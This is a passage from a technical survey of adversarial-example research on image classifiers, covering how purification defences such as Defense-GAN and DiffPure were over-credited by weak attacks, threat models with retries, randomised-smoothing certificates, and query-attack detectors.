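7. Release the code, so that others can find mistakes in the defence or the attack.

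Whether a defence works can depend entirely on what the attacker knows. MagNet, an earlier look-alike defence, cleans images with an autoencoder whose weights the attacker is assumed not to know. Samangouei and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits at $\epsilon=0.3$. One classifier with MagNet kept 69.4% accuracy under a transfer attack, but only 19.1% under a one-step white-box attack. Without MagNet, the same classifier did slightly better under the white-box attack, keeping 21.7%.

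Step 6 raises the budget to check that the attack works. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes, so if measured accuracy stays well above that, the attack is not working properly.

Athalye and colleagues listed other warning signs in 2018: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Each result shows that something is wrong, because the better-equipped attacker could have copied the weaker one.

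### Why gradients fail

Suppose a generator transforms the image $L$ times in a row. By the chain rule, the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the original input is

$$\nabla_x\mathcal L=J_1^{\top}J_2^{\top}\cdots J_L^{\top}\,\nabla_{T(x)}\mathcal L,$$

where the matrix $J_l$ describes how the output of step $l$ responds to its input. If each step shrinks the gradient by 5%, only 0.0035% of its length remains after 200 steps. If each step stretches it by 5%, it grows about 17,000 times. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign can ignore its length, but small errors also build up over the steps and can spoil its direction.

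Memory is another obstacle to computing this product, because standard software stores every intermediate result inside the network. A purifier that runs its network 100 times therefore needs about 100 times as much memory as one that runs it once. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

Some reconstructions have no useful derivative. If a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of ten, a tiny change in the input almost always leaves the output the same. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so a gradient attack leaves the input unchanged.

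### Ways to get a gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the real defence $T$ forwards, but on the way back replaces its derivative with that of a smooth function $g$ that behaves similarly:

$$\nabla_x\mathcal L\big(f(T(x)),y\big)\approx J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u\mathcal L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=T(x)}.$$

Attackers usually choose $g(x)=x$ because a look-alike should resemble its input. $J_g$ is then the identity matrix, so the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the look-alike as if it were the gradient at the input. This works well for rounding, because raising the input by ten brightness steps also raises the output by ten.

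BPDA with $g(x)=x$ works badly for diffusion, which shrinks most changes to less than a quarter of their length but stretches a few. The attacker wants the directions that survive, but this approximation treats all directions alike. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared it with gradients taken through the defence. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$. ADP and GDMP are diffusion-type purifiers like DiffPure, while DISCO uses a different kind of network.

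| Defence | BPDA | Gradient through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

Many designers had treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack available because they couldn't fit the full gradient computation into memory. Checkpointing solves this by saving only the image between one denoising step and the next. To compute the gradient, the attacker works backwards through the steps, rerunning each from its saved image and discarding the intermediate results after using them. This needs little more memory than a single step, but the attacker has to run the whole purification about twice.

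The gradient is exact only if the rerun matches the original. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in every earlier implementation they examined. One kind of mistake was rounding the time values passed to the diffusion model, so the rerun used slightly different times from the original. Some tools also ran the random copies one after another, which was so slow that testers averaged too few of them.

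To avoid the long chain, the attacker can differentiate through a surrogate process, in which the diffusion model removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for instance ten instead of a hundred. The gradient is approximate, but computing it takes much less memory, and the shorter chain contains less randomness. The tester then runs the attacked image through the full defence. Lee and Kim recommend the full gradient where it fits in memory and the surrogate where it doesn't.

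### Defense-GAN

Samangouei and colleagues argued that Defense-GAN's search would itself stop gradient attacks, because the attacker would have to differentiate through all of its steps. On handwritten digits, one classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 98.8% under a one-step white-box attack, and to 98.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, a stronger method that optimises the perturbation over many steps.

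In their own results, the same classifier, with the same defence settings and budget, kept 93.1% accuracy under a transfer attack from one substitute and 91.4% under a transfer attack from another. A white-box attacker could also use the stronger transfer attack, so white-box accuracy at that budget was at most 91.4%. The 98.8% figure was too high because the gradient attack worked badly.

They also found that accuracy under the one-step white-box attack rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200, and concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust. But a longer search also gives the attacker a worse gradient, which would raise accuracy under this attack too.

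In 2018, Athalye and colleagues searched over the codes of Defense-GAN's generator and found that it can produce images that look like the clean digit but fool the classifier. If Defense-GAN's own search were perfect, it would return such an image unchanged, so a better search would not fix the defence. The real search is imperfect and often returns a different image, which makes some of these attacks fail. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real system with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy.

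This was the one defence of the seven that they broke only partially. The 55% still overestimated its robustness, since the later search over codes that Morlock and Wang cite reduced accuracy to 3%.

### DiffPure's first re-evaluation

Nie and colleagues took gradients through DiffPure using the adjoint method. This method saves memory by solving an equation backwards in time to recover the purification's path instead of storing it. The gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on how closely the numerical solver retraces the path.

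Lee and Kim kept the attack the same and changed only how they computed the gradient. Under PGD with averaging, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate ones. The surrogate gradients were approximate and came from a shortened version of DiffPure's process, but they made the attack much stronger than the adjoint gradients, which are supposedly exact for the full process.

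The choice of attack also mattered. With surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.6%, almost 17 points higher than PGD did, probably because AutoAttack's main gradient attack keeps the best-scoring image so far. Against a random defence, the best score may come from a lucky draw, and the attack then continues from an image that isn't especially good. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also switched to PGD, computed exact gradients using checkpointing, and found that DiffPure and GDMP did worse than their designers had claimed.

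The weak attack had also misled the designers about how much noise to add. They had found that DiffPure did best against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at $t^*=0.1$, or 100 steps. When *ADBM* (2024), which proposed the adversarial diffusion bridge model, tested DiffPure with the full gradient, robust accuracy rose from 42.2% at 100 steps to 49.0% at 150, the highest level tested. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.9% over the same range.

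These tests use small samples because they need so much computation. Lee and Kim used 200 attack steps with 20 random draws per step. If each purification takes 100 network passes, attacking one image takes 400,000 passes, not counting the backward calculations. A surrogate with fewer passes per purification reduces this total in proportion. Lee and Kim tested 512 images and Kassis and colleagues tested 256, so their standard errors are about 2 and 3 percentage points respectively. Small differences between defences in these papers may therefore be noise.

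### How many tries to count

A random defence may classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If the attacker gets one try, the tester can run each image once. The tester learns little about any single image, but the average over the test set is an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

As with a random pool of networks, repeated tries make an attack much more likely to succeed. If an attacked image fools the defence on 10% of runs, twenty independent tries have about an 88% chance of at least one success. A tester who ran the image only once would have a 90% chance of recording it as safe.

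Two defences with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how well they withstand retries. In one, every image might fail on 10% of runs. In another, a tenth of the images might always fail and the rest never. Both score 90% with one run per image, but after twenty tries the first falls to 12% while the second stays at 90%.

Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), proved that a tester needs at least as many runs per image as the attacker has tries to get an unbiased estimate. With fewer runs, the usual estimate overstates the defence's robustness on average. They found that 46.3% of attacked images fooled DiffPure on some runs but not on others. DiffPure's average robust accuracy was 42.5%. Of the images, 22.7% survived all ten runs, compared with about 0.02% if every image had been equally vulnerable.

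Clean accuracy needs to be scored the same way as accuracy under attack. Without an attack, DiffPure classified 91.0% of images correctly on an average run, but only 76.6% correctly on all ten runs. The attack lowered this ten-run score from 76.6% to 22.7%. Kassis and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 89.1% beside their own ten-run scores for DiffPure. That figure probably comes from single runs, so comparing it with the ten-run scores overstates the attack's effect.

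A defender can also purify each input several times and return the most common label. With a 10% failure rate per run, a majority of eleven independent runs would be wrong only 0.03% of the time, and an attacker with twenty tries would have about a 0.6% chance of success. However, if the image fools 60% of runs and the wrong answers agree, the vote is wrong about 75% of the time. Voting protects against occasional failures, so the attacker has to find a perturbation that works on most runs. Each query takes eleven times as much computation.

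The average score is appropriate when an attacker has one try, and the worst score from several runs when the attacker can resubmit. A majority-vote score is relevant only if the deployed system takes a vote.

### Better attacks on DiffPure

Wang and colleagues also argued that averaging gradients over every run wastes effort. Some runs share a weakness, so one perturbation can fool all of them, but the other runs have gradients that point in conflicting directions, like those of the two networks whose opposite gradients cancel.

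The attack estimates how likely each run is to belong to the vulnerable group and weights its gradient accordingly. To save time, it computes only the classifier's part of the gradient for all ten runs, then sends the weighted sum back through one representative purification. This was almost as effective as differentiating through all ten and took roughly a tenth of the time. Using twenty runs instead of ten lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 1.4 points, so the results had not fully converged at ten.

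Kassis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with corrected gradients. The table lists results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$. The classifiers, test images and numbers of attack steps differ between teams, so small gaps between their results mean little.

| Tested by | Attack | Gradient | One run | Correct on all ten runs | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 74.4% | – | – |
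| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.6% | – | – |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 46.8% | – | – |
| *ADBM* | With averaging | Full | 42.2% | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | PGD | Full | 52.7% | 31.1% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Weighted | One representative run | 42.5% | 22.7% | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps | Corrected | 48.1% | – | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps | Corrected | – | 17.2% | 39.5% |
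| Kassis and colleagues | Weighted, 100 steps | Corrected | – | 10.2% | 38.3% |

(Wang's one-run figures are averages over ten runs. The 31.1% comes from Wang's own results, because the table in *DiffBreak* swaps it with the figure for GDMP.)

When the attacker has one try, the strongest results since 2023 are all between 42% and 48%. Better gradients and a more suitable attack caused the fall from 70.6% to this range. The further fall to 10% or 20% comes largely from allowing more tries, which is a different threat model, although the corrected gradients also helped.

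The lowest figures may also exaggerate what ten tries can achieve. Kassis and colleagues ran the defence ten times at every step of the attack and stopped as soon as it failed once. Over 100 steps, that allows up to 1,000 runs per image. If the defence failed on an image only once in 200 runs, the image would almost certainly count as broken, although an attacker who submitted it ten times would succeed only about 5% of the time.

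A separate experiment by Kassis and colleagues avoids this problem by testing only the final image, with 20 runs. DiffPure kept 30.9% accuracy despite the larger number of runs. That experiment used a shorter attack and a different classifier, so the bias may not explain the whole gap. Testers can avoid the bias by always scoring the final image on new random draws.

The two teams disagree about whether the weighting helps. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues found that it lowered DiffPure's majority-vote score by only three images out of 256. On GDMP, accuracy was about nine points higher under the weighted attack than under the ordinary one. Much of the weighting's apparent advantage may have come from faulty gradients in the attack it was compared with. Kassis and colleagues dismiss the seven-point difference in DiffPure's ten-run scores as random variation, but that is 18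 images, which seems a lot to put down to chance.

They found no consistent benefit from the extra loss terms in *DiffAttack* either. On ImageNet, one classifier kept 42.2% accuracy under DiffAttack and 32.8% under the ordinary attack, with predictions decided by majority vote in both cases.

Their clearest example of a faulty evaluation is MimicDiffusion, a later purifier. It generates an image from pure noise and uses the received image only to guide the denoising. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. Without this second gradient, the attack has no information about how the input affects the output. The designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy. When the missing gradient was included, robust accuracy fell to 25.8% under a majority vote of 128 runs and 2.7% under the worst-run score.

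### Attacks outside the usual budget

With majority voting, DiffPure still had almost 40% accuracy against attacks limited to 8 brightness steps per pixel. Kassis and colleagues suggest that such attacks change each pixel separately and the purifier's noise can hide these fine changes. They therefore designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It passes the image through a series of blurring filters, with different settings for each pixel, and optimises those settings to fool the whole defence.

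The attack limits LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that compares how a neural network responds to two pictures, but not how much a single pixel may change. With an LPIPS limit of 0.05 and majority voting, DiffPure kept at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

The smooth changes may exceed the $\epsilon=8/255$ budget, so this result doesn't mean that DiffPure's robust accuracy at that budget is near zero. It still matters for a service whose attackers only need the picture to look right to a person. Even with an adversarially trained classifier, DiffPure kept only 0.8% accuracy.

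Defenders have started to test against this attack. *TARO*, from May 2026, confirms that two standard diffusion purifiers fall to 0.0% accuracy and reports that its own purifier remains substantially more robust. That purifier also withstood images built against one of the two broken ones. The attack on *TARO* averaged over 20 random draws, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10, so a natural next test is whether accuracy keeps falling with more draws. Lee and Kim also proposed a defence, which purifies the image several times with gradually changing amounts of noise. It did better than earlier purifiers under their stronger attack.

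### Black-box attackers who adapt

An attacker can adapt to a look-alike defence without computing gradients through it. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences against an attacker who has some or all of the training images and can query the defended system for labels.

1. The attacker sends the training images to the defence and records the labels it returns.
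2. They train a substitute network on these labels instead of the correct ones, so the substitute imitates the generator and the classifier together, including their mistakes.
3. They run ordinary white-box attacks on the substitute and send the results to the defence.

The substitute is an ordinary network with good gradients, so the length of the purification doesn't matter. Using all the CIFAR-10 training images takes 50,000 queries. Mahmood's team also tested attackers with 75%, 50%, 25% and 1% of the training data, since a defence might withstand an attacker with 500 images and fail against one with 50,000.

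Each defence's score was the number of percentage points of accuracy it added under attack, compared with an undefended network. Seven of the nine defences added less than 25 points. One of the nine, ComDefend, compresses each image with one network, adds noise, and reconstructs the image with another network. Its designers had not published any black-box tests.

Mahmood and colleagues left out query attacks such as HopSkipJumpAttack, arguing that even a little randomness makes them perform poorly. Attackers can recover much of the lost performance by repeating queries or taking larger steps, so a complete test should include query attacks with several repeat counts and step sizes. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had still done little work on adaptive black-box attacks.

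### Comparing with the model alone

A high robust accuracy may come from the classifier rather than the defence around it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce et al., 2022) examined defences that do extra computation on each input. None was significantly better than an ordinary robust classifier, and some weakened the classifier they were protecting.

Lee and Kim found the same with SODEF, which adds a layer that solves a differential equation. The classifier alone kept 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.8% when the attacker used adjoint gradients, but with full gradients accuracy was 49.3%, lower than without SODEF.

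Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier that kept 60.0% accuracy by itself at $\epsilon=8/255$. With DiffPure, the strongest attack left 51.8% accuracy on an average run, and only about 35% of images were classified correctly in all ten runs. DiffPure with an ordinary classifier did worse, at 42.5%. At this budget, the adversarially trained network was more robust without the purifier. The network alone also needs one pass per query instead of a hundred, and retrying doesn't help the attacker because its answers don't change. Purification may be useful against attacks the training didn't cover, but the smooth changes in *DiffBreak* show that it doesn't stop all of those.

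### Standard tests and automated attacks

Parts of this work are easy to standardise. Testers can agree on how many times to run each image, and a shared toolkit can compute gradients correctly for a whole family of defences. Kassis and colleagues released a toolkit for diffusion purifiers that works with any classifier. Errors in earlier code had persisted for years, and the team found some of them by reading other researchers' published code.

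Choosing the attack is harder to automate. Tramèr and colleagues, who got past 13 published defences, wrote in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. They recommended attacking the whole defence directly, using an objective that reflects whether the attack succeeds, and keeping the attack as simple as possible. According to Fu and colleagues, another team built a tool in 2021 that automates part of the process.

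MimicDiffusion shows why running a standard attack isn't enough. AutoAttack runs automatically, but it can't supply a gradient that the software never computed. Checks on an attack would be easier to automate than the attack itself. Accuracy of 92.7% at 8 brightness steps should already have looked suspicious, and a program could have raised the budget to 0.5 and checked whether accuracy fell to chance.

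## Proven guarantees from voting over noisy copies

The robust accuracies in the earlier sections depend on which attacks the testers tried, and a better attack can lower them. Randomised smoothing gives an accuracy figure that no attack can lower, as long as the attacker stays within a stated distance of the original image. The service makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common class. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network's design and weights, the noise level and the number of copies. It holds because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap so much that the vote can change only a little.

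### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much the vote can change. Let $f$ be any classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose once noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each pixel value:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\,P\big(f(x+\sigma\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

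Suppose the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image whose Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance from $x$ is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal's cumulative distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $0.25\times2.56$, or about 0.64. If the wrong votes are split so that no wrong class gets more than 5%, the radius grows to 0.73.

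The proof looks for the worst possible $f$. When the attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The move does most damage if $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with the wrong class on the side the cloud is moving towards. Even then, the top class keeps a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, the top class keeps at least 75% of the votes after a move of 0.3, and its share can't fall to half until the move reaches 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $\sigma$ and the two probabilities alone, because for any longer move the winner of the vote would change for some $f$ with those probabilities.

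The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to networks of any size and to networks with random steps of their own. The smoothed classifier is a fixed function, so an attacker gains almost nothing by sending the same image again, whereas retries quickly defeat a random pool of networks.

### Sampling and abstaining

Nobody can compute a neural network's exact vote shares under noise, so the service has to estimate them. Cohen and colleagues do this as follows.

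1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class. The copies have to be new because the class may have won the first round partly by luck.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the class's true share, using a method that overestimates the share at most 0.1% of the time.
4. Treat all the other votes as if they went to a single rival, which gives a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. If the bound is no higher than one half, abstain.

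If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the class, the bound is about 0.87, and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to 0.56. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius is 0.63.

The number of copies limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous, because a finite sample can't rule out a small share of wrong votes. The limit is about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000, so using ten times as many copies increases the largest possible radius by less than a fifth.

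Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A service that needs only the smoothed classifier's answer, without a radius, can use far fewer. With 100 copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions without leaving the certified radius by altering an image until the top class barely leads. The guarantee rules out a wrong answer within that radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error, but it doesn't prevent abstentions.

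The 0.1% error rate holds only if the service draws fresh noise for each query. If it reused a known set of noise images, an attacker could search for an input on which those images give a wrong estimate of the true vote.

### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a standard deviation of about 127 brightness steps, and a classifier trained only on clean pictures performs poorly on it, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and colleagues, instead put a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which then receives a cleaned-up look-alike of every noisy copy. The theorem still holds because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as a single $f$.

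Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and trained nothing. They choose the diffusion time $t$ at which the noise level matches,

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t},$$

multiply the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and ask the model for its best guess at the clean picture. (Here $\sigma$ is on the diffusion model's own pixel scale.) The classifier then labels that guess, and the vote proceeds as before.

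This takes one pass through the diffusion model per copy, whereas diffusion purification usually takes many. The single guess is blurry but mostly faithful. The usual gradual denoising adds fresh noise at every step and tends to produce false sharp details, which can change what the picture shows. One CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at $\sigma=0.5$ rose from 64.0% with the single guess to 73.0% with a gradual method that adds no noise, but that method needed 35 passes per copy.

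### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Carlini and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 by 14 percentage points. At larger radii, the denoiser has to remove so much noise that even its single guess may show the wrong thing, and the advantage disappears.

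Later work has mostly tried to make the classifier more robust to the denoiser's mistakes. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) trains the classifier further on denoised pictures, but leaves out those the classifier isn't confident about, since the denoiser may have invented their content. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, do nearly the opposite. For each training picture, they draw random noise, adjust it by gradient ascent so that the denoised picture confuses the classifier more, and train on the result. Neither method invalidates the certificates, because the theorem holds however $f$ was trained.

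The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet by Euclidean radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing*, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Best method without a denoiser before 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
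| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Carlini's team say their method beats every earlier one up to a radius of 2, but in their own comparison an earlier method was slightly ahead at radii of 1.5 and 2.0.

Each row combines systems with different noise levels, but a service has to choose one level. For Carlini's system, $\sigma=0.25$ gives 82.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, but 0% at 1.0, because 10,000 copies limit the radius to 0.8. With $\sigma=1$, some pictures have a certified radius of 3, but clean accuracy falls to 60.0%.

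The 2025 figures come from only 100 pictures, so each has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran Carlini's method with a classifier trained further on ordinary denoised pictures, and it certified 68% at a radius of 0.5 and 39% at 2.0. Their own method certified six more pictures at the first radius and one more at the second. The evidence for an improvement is stronger on CIFAR-10, where they used 500 pictures and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 42.8% to 46.6%.

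Voting within each noisy copy, as well as across copies, can also raise certified accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) denoises each copy in several random ways and chooses that copy's label by a vote over the results. Going from one vote per copy to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy. The extra votes strengthen whichever class is already ahead, which helps on easy images and probably hurts on those where a wrong class leads.

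*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested against. The $\ell_1$ distance adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. The method gets these results by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, which also makes certification nearly ten times as fast. A certificate needs a lower bound on the real network's vote share, so these results are comparable with figures from sampling only if the method also bounds the error of its approximation.

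### How small the radius is

A Euclidean radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 values by about 25 steps, or 1,000 values by about 8. This is very little when spread over a whole picture. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget in tests of purification, moves it by 1.74. The same budget moves a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture by 12.2. Changing every value of that picture by a single step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, moves it by 1.5. The 74% at a radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover even a one-step change to every value.

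For the same reason, these percentages aren't comparable with DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8 steps per pixel. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rotates or smoothly blurs a picture, unless the total change stays within the radius.

### Between the certificate and the best attack

Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower limit apart from rare sampling errors, and accuracy under an attack, which is an upper limit. The gap can be wide because the certificate must hold for the worst $f$ that could have produced the observed votes, and the real network is usually less fragile. The confidence bound also lowers certified accuracy slightly.

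*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that a network traffic classifier's accuracy under attack was up to 30 points higher than its certified accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to a cautious confidence bound based on only 200 copies. A weak attack could also explain much of the gap. The attacker computed adversarial examples on a substitute built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and transferred them to the target. The comparison also mixes distances, because the attack had an $\ell_\infty$ budget and the certificate had a Euclidean radius of the same number. The Euclidean radius allows less total change, so the certificate covered a weaker attacker than the one tested.

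### Replacing the vote with one prediction

The main practical obstacle is the number of copies. Carlini's CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies a second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes. The reported ImageNet time is 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. The 10,000 copies behind each ImageNet certificate took about eight minutes if that figure is for a whole batch, or over four hours if it is for each copy.

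Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, replace the 10,000 passes with one. They first run the full vote on every training image and record the shares. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image. Its predictions may be too confident, so they compare them with sampled votes on a separate set of images and choose a correction $\delta$ large enough to cover most of the errors. For a new image, if the surrogate predicts a top share of $q_A$, the reported radius is

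$$\tilde R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_A-\delta).$$

With the surrogate, 70.3% of CIFAR-10 test images were both correctly classified and certified with a positive radius, compared with 70.9% with the full vote, and the gap was below one point on all four datasets. Preparing the CIFAR-10 surrogate took about 500 million passes, so it saves computation over the full vote only after about 50,000 queries. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues put the break-even point against methods that stop sampling early at 180,000 to 210,000 queries, but dividing the preparation passes by the passes saved per query gives 69,000 to 85,000.

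The surrogate's output is a certificate in a much weaker sense. Cohen's guarantee holds for each input separately, whoever chose it, with at most a 0.1% chance of failure from unlucky noise. The surrogate's guarantee is an average over images like those used to set the correction, and in the main results it allows the reported radius to be wrong for up to 25% of them. A stricter level needs a larger $\delta$, which shrinks the radii. An attacker isn't limited to typical images and can look for one on which the surrogate is confidently wrong.

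A second problem is that the radius, even when correct, only covers changes to the smoothed classifier's answer, while the service returns the surrogate's answer. The surrogate is an ordinary network that sees one clean copy of the image, and the proof does not rule out a small change to the image changing its answer. The method quickly estimates how robust the smoothed classifier is on normal traffic, but the service still has to take the vote to keep the original guarantee against an attacker.

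## Combining randomness, detection and look-alikes

Noise in the answers makes an attacker send more queries, which gives a detector more chances to catch the attack. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries against the account-based detector of Chen and colleagues and triggered 288 detections, or about one per 51 queries. If the service also randomised its answers, and the attacker sent every query ten times and took a majority vote, the attack would take 147,200 queries. At the same detection rate, it would trigger about 2,900 detections and use up ten times as many accounts.

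This is only an illustration. It assumes that the attack is otherwise unchanged and that the attacker doesn't disguise the repeats. In practice, ten votes would still leave some wrong answers, and the attack would need extra steps to recover from them.

A detector that rejects similar queries could stop the averaging. Blacklight, which compares fingerprints across all customers, would answer the first copy and reject the other nine. The attacker therefore has to make the copies look different, and two results from 2026 suggest that this is possible. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a label-only attack that adds Gaussian noise to the direction of each change, and Blacklight detected none of these attacks on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues got past Blacklight by moving one randomly chosen value in every block the length of a fingerprint window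 up or down by one full rounding level, so that hardly any window matched an earlier one. Neither attack was tested on a model with noisy answers.

Disguises have a cost when the answers are noisy, because changing the image also changes its score. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the service's noise, $\sigma_b$ the standard deviation that the disguises add, and $\Delta$ the score difference the attacker wants to measure. If the two kinds of variation are independent, the number of copies needed is

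$$K=2z^2\,\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma_b^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, $\Delta=0.02$ and $z=2$, the attacker needs 200 copies of each image without disguises. If disguises vary the score as much as the noise does, the attacker needs 400 copies, and if they vary it twice as much, 1,000. The attacker could cancel much of this extra variation by applying the same disguise to both images in a comparison, but the two queries would then resemble each other, and Blacklight rejects a query after a single match.

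The service could also return its first noisy answer to every similar query, much as AdvQDet does after an alarm. Copies of a query would then all get the same answer, so the attacker could not average out the noise without disguising the copies.

### Where the defences interfere

Noise can hide patterns that a detector needs. The detector by Lee and colleagues looks for serial correlation in the scores of similar queries. If the scores vary over the sequence with variance $S$ and the service adds independent noise with variance $N$, the correlation between neighbouring scores falls from $\rho$ to

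$$\rho'=\rho\,\frac{S}{S+N}.$$

With 50 queries and a shift of one place, the test detects an attack only if the correlation is at least about 0.31. Noise with the same variance as the scores lowers a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.4, which is still enough. Noise with twice the variance of the scores lowers it to 0.27, and the test misses the attack.

If the service adds noise only to the final scores, the detector can read the scores first. This doesn't work when the noise is in the input or hidden features, or when a random network answers each query. The service would then need a second, noise-free pass through a fixed model, which roughly doubles the computation. Even noise-free scores may drift less than usual, because noise slows the attacker's progress. Lee and colleagues did not test their detector on a randomised model.

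Detectors that look only at the inputs avoid this problem, but GWAD measures the angle between successive changes from one query to the next, and that angle is undefined when a query is repeated exactly. The service would need a separate rule for exact repeats, and it could not treat every repeat as an attack because honest customers send duplicates too.

A detector also has to examine each image before the look-alike stage replaces it. Diffusion purification with fresh random draws moves copies of the same picture much further apart than an attacker's probes are from each other, so the fingerprints of the look-alikes would rarely match.

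Mistakes on clean inputs also add up. Suppose noise makes 2% of the plain model's correct answers wrong, and a look-alike stage makes 6% wrong. If these mistakes are independent, the combined system keeps about 92% of the correct answers. It could do worse, because noise that is harmless on a sharp picture may change the label of a blurred look-alike.

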